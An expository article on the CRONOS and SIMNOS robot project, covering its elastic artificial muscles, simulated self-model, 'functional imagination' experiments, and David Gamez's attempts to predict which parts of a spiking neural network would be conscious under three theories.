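Engineers at MIT had already made motors behave more like muscles by putting a spring between the motor and the thing it moves. The stretch of the spring also shows how much force the motor is exerting. The commercial versions were too big, heavy and expensive for a robot with dozens of muscles, so Holland and Knight made a cheap version from the motors and gearboxes used in electric screwdrivers.

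Each motor wound a strong kite line around a 10 mm spindle. The line pulled on a length of shock cord, the stretchy rope used in bungee cords, and a second line connected the cord to the bone. As the cord tightened, it pulled on the limb, much as a contracting muscle pulls on a tendon. A standard motor could produce a tension of more than 520 newtons, about the weight of a 53 kg person. A better motor, driven beyond its normal rating, reached about 860 newtons, a little short of the roughly 1,000 that Holland and Knight thought some muscles would need.

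The artificial muscles differed from real ones in two ways that affected control. People can stiffen an arm by tensing opposing muscles, as you might before catching a heavy ball. But Marques and colleagues explain that the shock cord in the reworked robot stretched in proportion to the force over most of its range, so tensing both sides left the joint as springy as before. Human muscles and tendons also contain sensors for length and tension. CRONOS could measure how far each motor had turned, but Gamez reported in 2008 that stretch sensors for its tendons were still in development.

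### The eye

CRONOS had one eye, in the middle of its face. Holland and Knight chose this to simplify image processing. They defended the choice by saying that about 20% of people don't combine the views from their two eyes into a single picture with depth, yet perform normally on visual tasks. Gamez makes the same argument with a figure of 2 to 4%. If either figure is right, people can manage without this kind of depth vision, but most of those who do still have two eyes.

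The first camera was a colour webcam with a 25-degree field of view. The team later replaced it with a high-resolution camera that covered 90 degrees. Three small motors turned the eyeball from side to side, up and down, and around its line of sight, movements that a human eye makes with six muscles.

Software then made the image less detailed towards the edges to imitate the human retina, which provides sharp vision only in a small central area called the fovea. You can test this by staring at one word on this page and trying to read another a few lines below. A robot with this kind of vision has to point its eye accurately at an object to examine it.

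### Did CRONOS have 42 degrees of freedom?

Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) give CRONOS 42 degrees of freedom in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, an abstract for the Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness. Holland and Knight had listed 28 powered degrees of freedom when the robot had only one arm. That arm accounted for 14 of them, so adding a second arm gives 42.

| Part | Powered degrees of freedom | Human muscles imitated |
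|---|---|---|
| Eye | 3 | Muscles that turn the eyeball |
| Head and neck | 6 | Sternocleidomastoid, at the side of the neck, and simplified groups |
| Waist | 5 | Rectus abdominis, at the front of the abdomen, and simplified groups |
| Each shoulder | 7 | Front and side of the deltoid, pectoralis major, infraspinatus, teres minor, teres major, biceps |
| Each elbow | 2 | Triceps, brachialis |
| Each wrist | 4 | Simplified groups |
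| Each hand | 1 | Simplified group |

The total is right, but it is a count of motors. A degree of freedom usually means one independent way a mechanism can move. A hinged elbow has one, because it can only bend and straighten. CRONOS needed separate motors to bend and straighten its elbow, and Holland and Knight counted each one. Gamez's figures for SIMNOS show the difference, since the simulated robot had 41 muscles but monitored only 25 joint angles.

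People have about 650 skeletal muscles, so the builders had to leave most of them out. CRONOS had none of the leg muscles. The list also omits the trapezius, which moves the shoulder blade, the latissimus dorsi, which pulls the arm down and back, and the rear part of the deltoid. A single motor closed all the fingers of a hand together, so CRONOS could grip a cup but couldn't move its fingers separately to play the piano. The fingers opened passively when the motor relaxed. If a human-like self-model needs a human-like body, some of these omissions might matter, but Holland's argument gives no way to tell which.

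### How the body moved

Shaking CRONOS's hand moved its whole skeleton. Pushing its arm down bent the elbow, shifted the shoulder and twisted the spine. In a stiff robot, the joints would resist the push, and much less of it would reach the rest of the body.

The robot's own movements spread in the same way. When Holland and Knight moved a single joint, even jerkily, the forces travelled through the bones and elastic cords, and the whole body appeared to move smoothly together. They called this "passive coordination" and reported that everyone who had seen it found it natural and "biological looking". They don't say how many people saw it or whether any compared CRONOS with a conventional robot. But the result complicates the argument from recognition, because the lifelike movement came from the springiness of the body, without any intelligent control.

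The fingers of the first hand sometimes broke at their plastic hinges until the builders moulded two strands of kite line into each finger. The body's success surprised Holland, who compared it to sending a rocket to the Moon and discovering Teflon for frying pans.

More seriously, the body made it hard for the robot to see. The eye needed a steady platform, but it sat on top of a long, springy neck, so even a slight change in load could shake it. People have the same problem and solve it partly with the balance organs in the inner ear. Holland and Knight ordered a motion sensor to do a similar job.

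The arm's response to weight was just as troublesome. Holland and Knight concluded that the controller would have to predict the load's effect for almost every movement, which they found "somewhat daunting". They wrote that they were "no closer to solving any of these problems" than when they started, though they thought they were moving in the right direction. Marques, Newcombe and Holland (2007) then used SIMNOS to test two simple ways of presetting the muscles to hold the arm in position. Changes in load still disturbed the arm, but adding a controller that corrected errors as they arose considerably reduced the lasting part of the disturbance.

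## What could the robots do with their internal models?

Before CRONOS, Holland and Goodman tested internal models on a much simpler robot, a simulated version of the Khepera, which is a wheeled research robot small enough to hold in one hand, with sensors that detect nearby obstacles. The simulated robot built a model of its journeys and could use that model to steer and to notice when something was wrong. CRONOS later used SIMNOS for a harder job, trying out ways of knocking over an object before moving its real arm.

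### A small robot that recorded its journeys

Holland and Goodman wanted to make a simple robot steadily more intelligent. A Khepera suited the first stage because it has few sensors, so researchers can examine everything in its model.

They used a method that Fredrik Linåker and Lars Niklasson had published in 2000, the Adaptive Resource-Allocating Vector Quantizer (ARAVQ). It takes advantage of the fact that a robot's readings often stay much the same for a while. A robot following a wall, for example, keeps roughly the same distance and speed, so there is little point in storing every reading. In the experiments that Gamez describes in his review, Holland and Goodman programmed the Khepera to follow walls and avoid obstacles, and ARAVQ built up a model as it drove around. The method works like this:

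1. At regular intervals, the program takes a sample of all the sensor readings and motor outputs, and treats it as one list of numbers.
2. It averages the last few samples, so that one noisy reading makes less difference.
3. It checks whether the recent samples are close to their own average, which means that the robot's situation is stable, and whether they are unlike anything stored so far.
4. If both are true, it stores the average as a new "concept".
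5. It labels each moment with the stored concept that fits best, and records a journey as a series of concepts with the number of times each one repeats.

In the third step, the program compares *s*, the average distance of the recent samples from their own average, with *m*, their average distance from the nearest stored concept. It creates a new concept only if *s* is below a stability limit and *m* exceeds *s* by at least a novelty limit.

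Suppose a robot has a single sensor and has stored one concept, a reading of 9. The stability limit is 0.5 and the novelty limit is 1. (These numbers are invented.) As the robot approaches a wall, it reads 9, 8, 6 and 5. The average is 7 and *s* is 1.5. The situation is still changing, so the program stores nothing. Then the robot settles beside the wall and reads 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 and 5.0. *s* is now 0.1 and *m* is 4, so the program stores 5 as its second concept.

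A whole journey can be very short when written in concepts. Imagine a robot with eight range sensors and two wheels that drives once round an empty rectangular room, keeping the wall on its right. It needs two concepts: A is "wall close on the right, driving straight", and B is "wall ahead and on the right, turning left". The record of this invented trip would be:

A × 40, B × 6, A × 25, B × 6, A × 40, B × 6, A × 25, B × 6

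The robot took 154 samples of ten numbers each during the trip, or 1,540 numbers. The record needs only 36, with ten for each concept plus a label and a count for each of the eight stretches. But it loses detail. If the robot passed a thin chair leg in two samples, its readings might not stay stable long enough to form a concept, and the chair leg would be missing from the record.

### Turning the record back into a map

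Linåker and Niklasson called the reverse process "inversion". To invert the record of the rectangular room, you could start anywhere on a sheet of paper. Concept A includes the wheel speeds, which tell you how far the robot moved in one sample, say a centimetre, and the range readings, which tell you where to mark the wall. Repeating this 40 times gives a straight path 40 cm long with a wall on its right. Six samples of B, at 15 degrees each, turn the path through a right angle, and after the last corner the path returns to its starting point.

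Inversion let Holland and Goodman look directly at the robot's internal model, as they would need to do to watch a more intelligent robot's models for signs of consciousness. But a map drawn from motor commands is only accurate if the robot moves as commanded. Schenck, Hasenbein and Möller (2016), in *Detecting Affordances by Visuomotor Simulation*, found that when they commanded their own wheeled robot to turn 15 degrees, it turned about 13.7. After six of those turns, the robot would have turned about 82 degrees, but the map would show 90.

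Holland and Goodman then examined what the model was good for. Gamez reports that it could control the simulated robot accurately, cope with new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions. The rectangular room shows how one record could do all four jobs:

- Each concept pairs sensor readings with wheel speeds, so finding the concept that matches the current readings also gives the robot its next movement.
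- If the front sensor fails, the other readings may be enough to identify the concept, which then supplies the missing value.
- If the robot meets a corner after 12 samples along a wall that should last for 25, someone has probably put a box in the way.
- If the robot needs to get to a particular corner, the counts show which way round is shorter.

These experiments support the early part of Holland's argument, since they show that even a very simple robot can build a useful internal model from its own experience. They offer no support for the part about separate models of the body and the world. "Wall on the right, driving straight" mixes a fact about the room with a fact about what the robot is doing, and no part of the record models the robot alone. Holland and Goodman had guessed that the key stage for consciousness would come when one world model split into two, and the Khepera's model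 had not split.

The record also mostly covers the past. Holland's argument requires an agent to predict the results of actions it has never tried, and a log of one trip around a room is of little use for predicting what would happen if the robot cut across the middle.

Two later experiments with simulated Kheperas, which Gamez also describes, came closer to imagination. Tom Ziemke, Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Germund Hesslow used artificial evolution to produce a robot with one neural network that controlled its movements and another that predicted its next sensor readings. When they cut off the real readings, the robot steered by its own predictions and behaved much as it had before. John Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Ziemke then combined prediction with ARAVQ. They trained a network to predict the next concept and fed each prediction back in as if it had happened, so the robot could run through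 a journey without moving. They also inverted the result to draw a picture of what the robot had "imagined".

Both robots imagined continuing with what they normally did. To choose between actions, a robot also has to imagine doing something else.

Holland and Goodman did not build the series of increasingly sophisticated robots they had planned. *Book review: Machine Consciousness*, which reviewed the book containing their paper, complained that they appeared to have worked only with ARAVQ simulations. When Holland got the money for a real robot, he moved straight from a small wheeled machine to a human-sized one with springy arms.

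### SIMNOS, the simulated copy of CRONOS

ARAVQ would not have helped CRONOS much. You can roughly predict where a Khepera will go from how fast its wheels are turning, but CRONOS's springy arm was much less predictable. Marques and colleagues explain in their Nokia workshop abstract that the team made a forward model of the robot by simulating the physics.

The team built SIMNOS with PhysX, a physics engine of the kind video games use. It represents the world as a collection of solid objects, each with a shape, mass, position and speed. In each short time step, it adds up the forces on every object from gravity, springs and collisions, calculates how they change the object's speed, and moves the object slightly. If the masses and springs are right, SIMNOS's spine will twist when its arm swings, without anyone having to program the twist separately.

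In his thesis, Gamez explains how the team matched SIMNOS to the real robot. They gave each simulated part a suitable size and mass but simplified the shapes where they could, for example by replacing a knobbly bone with a cylinder of the same dimensions and weight distribution. They modelled the muscles as springs attached at the same points as on the real skeleton. A real spring loses energy as it moves, so they added enough damping that SIMNOS wobbled slightly before coming to rest, as CRONOS did.

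SIMNOS's surroundings could contain simple shapes such as boxes, or more complicated objects that the team designed in 3D graphics software. The simulated world did not yet include cloth or liquids, so SIMNOS could practise pushing a cup over but not pouring from it.

Simulating the body was useful only if it could be done quickly. To test the simulation's speed, the team gave SIMNOS's muscles random settings and dropped a new ball onto its table at each of 3,000 time steps, so that the balls hit the robot, the table and one another. With 300 objects in the scene, the simulation could run in real time if each step covered more than a fiftieth of a second.

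That was impressive for the time, but planning requires a simulation that runs faster than real time. If a swing of the arm takes two seconds, simulating 20 different swings at normal speed takes 40 seconds, and by then someone may have moved the object. A scene with one object on a table is much easier to simulate than one with 300 balls, so the team could probably have run it faster than real time, but the robot would still have had to pause before each action to run the simulations.

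Gamez writes that SIMNOS moved as fluidly as CRONOS, spread loads through its body in the same way and was about as hard to control. This is good evidence that the team had modelled the body's general behaviour. But planning a movement requires predicting where the hand will be, and two springy arms can sway in very similar ways yet stop several centimetres apart.

### Keeping the model up to date

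To pick up a cup, the robot needs an accurate model of where the cup is as well as of its own body. If someone moves the cup and SIMNOS still has it at the old position, the robot will plan a reach to where the cup used to be.

The team planned to solve this with simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. SLAM estimates the robot's position and the positions of the objects around it together, because the robot starts out knowing neither and needs each to work out the other. It follows features of the scene as the camera moves and finds the layout and camera path that best fit the changes in the image. This suited a robot with one eye, because nearby things shift more across the image than distant ones when the eye moves, which helps the robot estimate how far away they are.

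According to Gamez's review, information from the eye would continually update SIMNOS and its virtual surroundings to match the real robot and room. The robot would then use the updated model "offline" to choose an action.

This was still a plan when Gamez wrote the review in 2007. A year later, the team had not finished an interface that would let CRONOS send its sensory data in the same form as SIMNOS, so Gamez connected the simulated neural network in his thesis only to SIMNOS. SLAM would have corrected only some kinds of error. It could detect that a cup had moved, but it could not by itself detect that a cord in the robot's shoulder had loosened since the team last measured it.

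### Functional imagination

Marques and Holland called the ability they wanted "functional imagination". *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination* (Marques, Holland and Newcombe, 2008) defines it as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense as a result, and behave better because of it. Because of the last condition, a robot that simulated a hundred ways of lifting a cup and then chose one at random would not have functional imagination.

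The paper identifies five components that a system needs. Schenck and colleagues summarise the requirements as Marques and Holland presented them a year later, and they fall into five groups:

1. The system can hold a motor command without carrying it out. CRONOS must be able to "swing" its arm in imagination while the real arm stays on the table.
2. It can produce sensory states for itself, such as an image of a fallen bottle while the real bottle is still standing.
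3. It can predict what it will sense in the future. For CRONOS, this means getting from the imagined swing to the image of the bottle.
4. It has a goal, and a way to judge how well a predicted sensory state meets it.
5. It has a way to select an action.

The first three closely match Hesslow's simulation theory, set out in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception*. The last two use simulation to make decisions. The blindfolded Khepera had the first three in some form, but it did not compare possible actions.

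Marques and colleagues claim that their five components may be necessary and sufficient. This is easy to believe if the claim is only about functional imagination as they define it. It's partly true by definition, since a system can't predict the "sensory-based consequences" of its actions without representing anything in sensory terms. But a robot could plan well without the second component, by reading the bottle's predicted position straight from the physics engine without producing an image of it. The claim is also about what a system needs to imagine usefully, so a system with all five components might still experience nothing.

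The paper also describes how malfunctions in such a system could resemble some human disorders. We can think of two possible examples. If the robot failed to hold back an imagined command, it would carry out actions it was only considering. If it mistook an imagined image for a real one, it would see a bottle that wasn't there, like a person hallucinating.

The second example raises a difficulty for Holland's argument about consciousness, in which the self-model takes the world model for the real world. A robot that uses functional imagination has to keep track of which bottle is real, or it will register the bottle as already knocked over and stop. So although the simulated arm can treat the simulated bottle as real, the robot as a whole must not. People can usually tell imagined events from real ones too.

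A typical test in the paper uses one physics simulation inside another. The outer simulation represents the real robot, and the inner one is that robot's model of itself. This makes it convenient to check whether the five components work together, because nothing breaks when the robot makes a mistake. The test is also easier than one in the real world, because the programmer can make the inner model an exact copy of the outer robot, which nobody could do for CRONOS.

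### Knocking down an object

Marques, Knight, Newcombe and Holland presented the test on the real robot at the 2008 Nokia workshop. The programme, in Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008), lists their talk in a session on imagination and phenomenology that Hesslow chaired.

CRONOS had to knock down an object on a table. It did its trial and error in simulation, rather than by swinging its real arm in different ways until one worked. SIMNOS tried an action in the simulated world, and the computer drew the result as an image. CRONOS then used its own sensory system to check from the image whether the action had worked. If it hadn't, SIMNOS tried another. Once an action worked in simulation, CRONOS carried it out with its real arm.

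Drawing an image and then analysing it is a roundabout way to find out whether a simulated object has fallen over, because the physics engine already contains that information. Marques and colleagues did it this way because people seem to use much of the same machinery for imagining something as for seeing it, which would explain why the two feel alike. They copied this feature of human imagination by passing the imagined scene through the robot's sensory system. This is also practical, because the robot can use the same test for a fallen object on images from the camera and from the simulation.

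Marques and colleagues describe the experiment as successful and claim to have implemented functional imagination on a robot whose structural complexity approaches a human's. "Approaches" somewhat overstates it, since CRONOS had no legs, but CRONOS was certainly much harder to simulate than a Khepera. Their abstract doesn't report how many trials they ran, how often CRONOS knocked the object down, how far its real movements differed from SIMNOS's predictions, or how the system came up with actions to try. Marques and Holland's paper *Architectures for Functional Imagination*, which Holland added to the ECCEROBOT file collection in 2010, also describes work with both CRONOS and SIMNOS.

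The result shows that the whole process can work on a springy, human-like robot at least some of the time. This was an achievement, given how hard the arm was to control. But it's weak evidence that the robot needed imagination, because a robot with no internal model could knock something over quite often by sweeping its arm across the table.

A better test would be to put a wine glass next to the object and ask CRONOS to knock down only the object. The sweeping arm would break the glass, while a robot that could predict its elbow's path might avoid it. The team could also have run CRONOS on the same tasks with and without SIMNOS. The abstract has no such comparison, so it doesn't show whether CRONOS met Holland's own condition that an agent must do better with simulation than without it.

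### How a small error can spoil a plan

An invented example shows why the accuracy of SIMNOS matters so much. Suppose CRONOS has to topple a tall bottle with a base 6 cm wide. A slow push near the top tips the bottle over, while a slow push near the bottom makes it slide. The height where sliding changes to tipping is the width of the base divided by twice the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly the bottle grips the table. If the coefficient is 0.25, that height is 6 ÷ (2 × 0.25), or 12 cm.

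In SIMNOS, a push at 14 cm knocks the simulated bottle over, so CRONOS selects this action. But the cords in the real shoulder are a little softer than the simulated ones, so the arm sags by 3 cm and the hand meets the bottle at 11 cm. The bottle slides across the table, still upright. The 3 cm error changed the result because the chosen action was so close to the dividing line between toppling the bottle and sliding it.

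Simulating more actions does not fix this and can make it worse. A robot that searches through hundreds of simulated actions will pick whichever one looks best in the simulation, but that action may look best only because the simulation is wrong about it. The longer the robot searches, the more chances it has to find an action like this.

Errors also build up over time, because the simulation uses its prediction for each moment as the starting point for the next. Schenck and colleagues measured this on their wheeled robot. They had its forward model predict 50 movements in a row, using only its own previous predictions, and compared the result with what the robot's camera saw. On average, the obstacles were 35.5 pixels from their predicted positions. The image was 1,571 pixels wide and covered a full circle, so the error was about 8 degrees. This was accurate enough for their purpose, which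 was to tell a corridor from a dead end, but they tested the model on the same journeys they had used to build it, which made the test fairly easy.

When the robot simulated driving forward over a long distance, their model also sometimes showed faraway obstacles moving further off and growing larger at the same time. Schenck and colleagues had to add a correction to prevent this. A physics simulation such as SIMNOS wouldn't make this mistake, because the size of a simulated box doesn't depend on its distance. But SIMNOS had dozens of springs whose stiffness could be slightly wrong, and CRONOS's arm was much harder to predict than a wheeled robot that moves in small fixed steps.

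One remedy is to choose actions that still work when the model is slightly wrong. For the bottle, the robot could simulate each push several times with slightly different spring settings, and prefer a push at 18 cm that always works to one at 14 cm that sometimes fails. The robot could also compare the results of its actions with its predictions and adjust the model. It would then begin to learn about its own body instead of relying on its builders' measurements.

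### What was still missing

Evans-Pughe quotes Holland as saying that the team spent most of the project building the infrastructure: the robot, the internal model, and a way for the robot to look at the world, put what it saw into the model and make decisions. The team could "turn it loose and see what it did and what it preferred doing" only after that, a year after the project's official end.

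Even then, the system was not running reliably. Holland told Evans-Pughe that he still wanted CRONOS to move around freely and do things in the real world while SIMNOS ran "inside" it and simulated alternative strategies. In the knocking experiment, by contrast, the researchers had chosen the task and the robot only had to find a way to do it, so an experiment like that can't show what a robot prefers.

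After that, Holland expected "another mountain of engineering work" on the structures that would make up SIMNOS's "internal ideas of itself". This admission is important because the argument for consciousness depends on the self-model. SIMNOS was a detailed model of a body, including the length of the arm and the positions of the muscles, and the robot could run the simulation to find out what the arm could reach. But a person's idea of themselves also includes many facts that a model of their bones and muscles wouldn't contain, such as that they're clumsy with their left hand, get impatient with fiddly jobs, or broke a vase last week.

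Holland thought that memory, especially episodic memory, would be particularly important. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (McLelland, Schacter and Addis, 2022) traces the term to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 distinguished memories of specific events from general knowledge, which he called semantic memory. Knowing what usually happens at a wedding is semantic memory, while remembering what it was like to be at your sister's wedding is episodic memory.

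*Functional embodied imagination and episodic memory* (Holland and Marques, 2009) proposes a way to extend robot imagination to episodic memory. It starts from the finding that people reconstruct the past, using processes closely linked to the ones they use to imagine things, rather than replaying it like a video recording. So a robot that can already imagine an action may have much of what it needs to remember one. The paper considers how to extend the team's imagination architectures, which were developed on SIMNOS and CRONOS, according to ECCEROBOT's *File Repository*. It is a proposal for future work and doesn't report a robot with episodic memory.

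If CRONOS knocked over a bottle and it rolled off the table, the robot could save the bottle's position, the command it sent to its arm and the time, without storing a film of the event. To remember the event, it would set up the same scene in SIMNOS and run the command again. Unlike CRONOS, the smaller Khepera robot already had a record of a particular journey in its list of concepts and counts, but it had no self-model with which to replay it.

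Such a memory would take little storage space, and it could help the robot plan by letting it rerun a failed action with a small change to see whether it would have worked. *Prospection in cognition* (Vernon, Beetz and Sandini, 2015) later made a related case for giving robots that simulate the future a joint memory for events and skills. But a memory that depends on SIMNOS would inherit SIMNOS's mistakes. If the simulated shoulder was too stiff, CRONOS might "remember" toppling a bottle that had really slid across the table, unless it had also stored what its eye saw at the time.

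## How did the team look for signs of consciousness?

Even if the team had given CRONOS everything Holland wanted, including a memory, they would still have needed a way to tell whether it was conscious. They couldn't ask it, because it had no language.

Many researchers in the field set the question of experience aside. In the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), from the British artificial intelligence society AISB, Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance describe an "engineering" approach. Researchers who take this approach consider their work successful if they build a system that does the kinds of things humans need consciousness to do. By that standard, the team could have succeeded with a robot that felt nothing.

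Gamez worked on the harder question of whether a machine experiences anything, which belongs to the last of the four categories in his review. Trying to determine whether an artificial system has conscious states, and to describe them, is called synthetic phenomenology. In his thesis, Gamez turned each of three existing theories of consciousness into a rule that a computer could apply, then used the rules to predict which parts of a neural network were conscious, and when.

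### A network that avoided blue

The network had 17,544 simulated neurons and 698,625 connections. Gamez wanted the neurons to communicate in brief pulses called spikes, as brain cells do. No existing simulator suited him, so he wrote SpikeStream, which could handle up to 100,000 neurons and exchange spikes with a robot. It saved time by updating a neuron only when a spike reached it.

The network controlled the eye of SIMNOS, the simulated copy of CRONOS. SIMNOS faced a red cube and a blue cube, far enough apart that it could see only one at a time. Gamez locked its head and body so that only the eye could move, and the eye had 25 possible positions. He also wired the network to treat red as good and blue as bad. The network's ten layers had names such as "Emotion" and "Motor Cortex", but he meant the names only as hints about which parts of the brain had inspired the layers.

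During 50 simulated seconds of training, random activity in the network moved the eye around. A copy of each eye command also travelled to the layers that processed red and blue images. It arrived after a short delay, at the same time as the image from the eye's new position, and the network strengthened the connections between the command and the image. After training, the command alone could produce roughly what the eye would see after the movement.

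The trained network worked like this:

1. The eye moved at random until the blue cube came into view.
2. The sight of blue silenced the Emotion layer, which had been suppressing a layer called Inhibition. Inhibition became active and blocked both the images coming in and the eye commands going out.
3. The network went on producing eye commands at random. The eye stayed still, but each command called up the image that the network had learned to associate with it.
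4. When a command called up red, Emotion became active again and silenced Inhibition. The command then reached the eye, which turned towards the red cube.

This is a small version of what Marques and Holland called functional imagination. The imagined images were reasonably close to the real ones, though they were often too large, and sometimes several appeared at once.

Gamez compared the network with and without imagination in five pairs of runs, each lasting 100 simulated seconds. With imagination, the part of the network that responded to blue images was much less active. But some of this improvement was automatic, because the network blocked all images while it was imagining. A robot that shut its eye whenever it saw blue would also have done well on this measure.

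Gamez admitted that a reflex turning the eye away from blue might have worked just as well. He expected imagination to do better in a room full of blue objects, where a random turn would probably land on another one. But imagination often took more than five simulated seconds to find red, and the eye kept pointing at the blue cube all that time, so the method would be a poor way to avoid looking at the sun.

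### How much information does a system integrate?

One of the three theories came from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed in 2004 that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information. A camera chip doesn't integrate information in this sense. Its million light sensors can record an enormous number of different pictures, but no sensor affects any other. If you cut the chip in half, each half would work as before, but if you cut a brain in half, each side would lose the influence of the other.

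Tononi's measure of integration, Φ (phi), is the amount of information that the two sides of a system can pass to each other across its weakest link. The calculation uses entropy, written *H*, which measures how uncertain something is. Tossing a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while tossing a coin with two heads has zero entropy because the result is certain.

Take two units, A and B, that can each be on or off, and let each copy the other. To find how much A affects B, you take control of A, switch it on and off at random, and watch how B responds:

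- A is on half the time, so *H*(A) = 1 bit.
- B copies A, so it is also on half the time, and *H*(B) = 1 bit.
- A's setting and B's response always match. The pair has only two possible combinations, not four, so *H*(A,B) = 1 bit.

The effective information from A to B is then:

EI(A→B) = *H*(A) + *H*(B) − *H*(A,B) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

Repeating the test from B to A gives another bit, for a total of two. A pair can be split in only one way, so Φ = 2 bits. If B copied A but A didn't depend on B, Φ would be 1 bit, and if neither depended on the other, it would be 0.

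If we add a third unit, C, with no connections, we can separate it from A and B without cutting any link, so Φ for all three together is 0. Tononi calls a group a "complex" if its Φ is above zero and it doesn't belong to a larger group with a higher Φ. A and B therefore form a complex, and C is outside it. In a system with several complexes, the one with the highest Φ is the "main complex", and Tononi held that only this part is conscious.

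For groups of more than two units, you have to find the weakest cut. Cutting off a single unit often looks weakest just because one unit can't carry much information. Tononi and his colleague Olaf Sporns corrected for this by dividing the effective information across each cut by the maximum entropy of the side with less capacity. They used the result only to choose the cut, and Φ is the undivided effective information across that cut.

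The number of possible cuts grows very quickly as units are added. Each unit can go on either side of the cut or stay out of the group, so 10 units allow 28,501 cuts and 20 units allow about 1.7 billion. Gamez estimated that a full analysis of his network would take around 10^9000 years.

He therefore grew each group from a single neuron, adding connected neurons and keeping them if Φ went up. On small test networks from Tononi and Sporns, this method found all the complexes with the highest Φ. On his own network he had to approximate further. He tested only some of the possible ways to divide each group, which usually makes Φ look too high, and abandoned groups that grew too large.

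Gamez found a complex of 91 neurons with a Φ of 103, the highest of any complex he identified, and treated it as the main complex. But he also reported that some groups had reached a Φ of 129 before they hit his size limit. If that figure is roughly right, the 91 neurons were not the main complex, and Tononi's theory would place consciousness in a different group.

### Where the three theories disagreed

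The second theory was by Igor Aleksander, who later examined the thesis. He had listed five mechanisms he thought consciousness required: depiction, imagination, attention, volition and emotion. Depiction, which he considered the most important, means combining what the senses detect with the position of the muscles, so that the system represents a thing "out there" instead of a flat picture. For example, some neurons in a monkey's brain respond to a spot of light only when the eyes are pointing in a particular direction.

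To find neurons that did this, Gamez fired a random 20% of the neurons in the layer that received images and checked which other neurons' activity carried information about the pattern. He repeated the test with a layer that represented eye positions. He then scored each neuron by the weaker of the two links, because a neuron that is only weakly linked to where the eye is pointing is closer to a photograph. For example, a neuron with a score of 0.6 for vision and 0.1 for eye position got 0.1.

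The third theory was Metzinger's. He considers three of his eleven constraints enough for the simplest kind of consciousness. The system must have a single coherent model of the world, the model must be present in a "now", and it must be transparent, so that the system can't recognise it as a model. Gamez used Φ to measure coherence. For the "now", he checked whether a neuron's best complex included a layer with feedback loops, which can keep activity going after its cause has gone.

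He didn't measure transparency, because nobody knew how. He argued that the network had no sensors to detect its own workings, so there was no reason to think it less transparent than a brain. The same argument would apply to a thermostat, which has no such sensors either. This matters because transparency is the idea Holland borrowed from Metzinger, and the project's one formal test of Metzinger's theory assumed the network was transparent.

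The three rules gave these predictions:

| Theory | What Gamez measured | Parts that could be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Tononi | Membership of the complex with the highest Φ | 91 neurons: all of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few others |
| Aleksander | The weaker of a neuron's links to vision and eye position | The two layers that combined eye commands with red and blue images, 8,192 neurons in all |
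| Metzinger | Φ, plus a feedback loop in the neuron's best complex | Almost the whole network |

All three theories implied that some of the network could be conscious. The share was about 0.5% under Tononi's theory, up to 47% under Aleksander's and nearly 100% under Metzinger's.

Gamez then applied the rules to a recording of about 0.9 simulated seconds of the network's activity. A red object drifted in and out of view, and a blue one appeared about 0.4 seconds in. The network switched to imagination almost at once, imagining blue and then, about 0.2 seconds later, red. Soon afterwards the eye was looking at a real red object.

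According to Tononi's theory, only the activity in the Emotion and Inhibition layers was conscious. Neither layer represented anything the eye saw or did, so Gamez concluded that the network would have been conscious without being conscious *of* anything. This result depends partly on his own test for what a neuron represents. Tononi had suggested that the character of an experience comes from the relationships inside the complex, and Gamez accepted that this might lead to a different prediction.

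On Aleksander's theory, the network would have experienced patches of red and blue in a world outside itself, but it could not have told the imagined patches from the real ones. It would therefore have chosen its eye movements unconsciously and carried them out consciously. On Metzinger's theory, it would have been conscious of both the planning and the movement.

In the recording, the activity that was conscious according to Tononi's theory didn't overlap at all with the activity that was conscious according to Aleksander's. At most one of these predictions can be right, and the network couldn't report which.

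Gamez nevertheless wrote that he could reasonably claim to have created "an extremely limited form of consciousness for SIMNOS", and so to have achieved one of the main aims of CRONOS. The claim holds only if at least one of the theories is true and he translated it correctly. The positive results for all three theories add less support than they seem to, because he had designed the network around Aleksander's five mechanisms to make consciousness more likely, and his tests of Tononi's and Metzinger's theories both relied on Φ.

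### Ranking machines by their resemblance to people

The three theories are about how a system is organised, so you could accept any of them and still wonder whether a system made of silicon can feel anything. Gamez thought no experiment could settle this. If surgeons replaced your neurons with chips that did exactly the same job, you would still say you were conscious, whether or not you were.

He therefore proposed a scale that ranks machines by how closely their construction resembles a human brain, on the assumption that people find consciousness more believable in things built like themselves. A machine gets a weight between 0.1 and 1 for each feature, and multiplying the weights gives its total. His own network scored as follows:

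| Feature | The network | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Similar to a brain | 1 |
| Speed | About ten times slower | 0.55 |
| Organisation | Neurons in a brain-like arrangement | 1 |
| What the neurons are made of | Computer code | 0.1 |
| Molecules and atoms inside the neurons | Not modelled | 0.1 |
| Parts working at the same time | Some of them | 0.55 |
| Analogue or digital | Digital | 0.1 |

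The product is about 0.0003, which put the network in 111th place out of 192. Gamez converted places into ratings by giving first place a 1 and subtracting 1/192 for each place below it, so the network's rating was 1 − 110/192, or 0.43. A human brain rates 1, living neurons that control a simulated animal rate 0.99, and IDA, a program that finds jobs for naval personnel, rates 0.245.

An early paper on the scale, *An Ordinal Probability Scale for Synthetic Phenomenology*, appeared in the AISB proceedings. Despite the word "probability" in the title, the scale gives only an order, so a rating of 0.43 doesn't mean a 43% chance of consciousness. Like finishing places in a race, the ratings don't show how far apart the systems are.

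Gamez presented the scale as a prediction of what people would say about different machines, but he hadn't surveyed anyone to check it. He chose the weights himself and called the choice "somewhat arbitrary". He meant the scale for machines that already behave like a person or another creature that people accept as conscious. His network could only move an eye, so its rating describes how people might judge a far more capable machine built in the same way.

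### How much are the predictions worth?

Gamez wanted to express the network's consciousness as a percentage of a waking person's, such as 5%, but he couldn't because nobody had measured Φ for a waking human brain. Without that measurement, he could compare the Φ of different parts of the network, but he couldn't tell whether a Φ of 103 meant a rich experience or almost none. His scores for depiction had the same problem.

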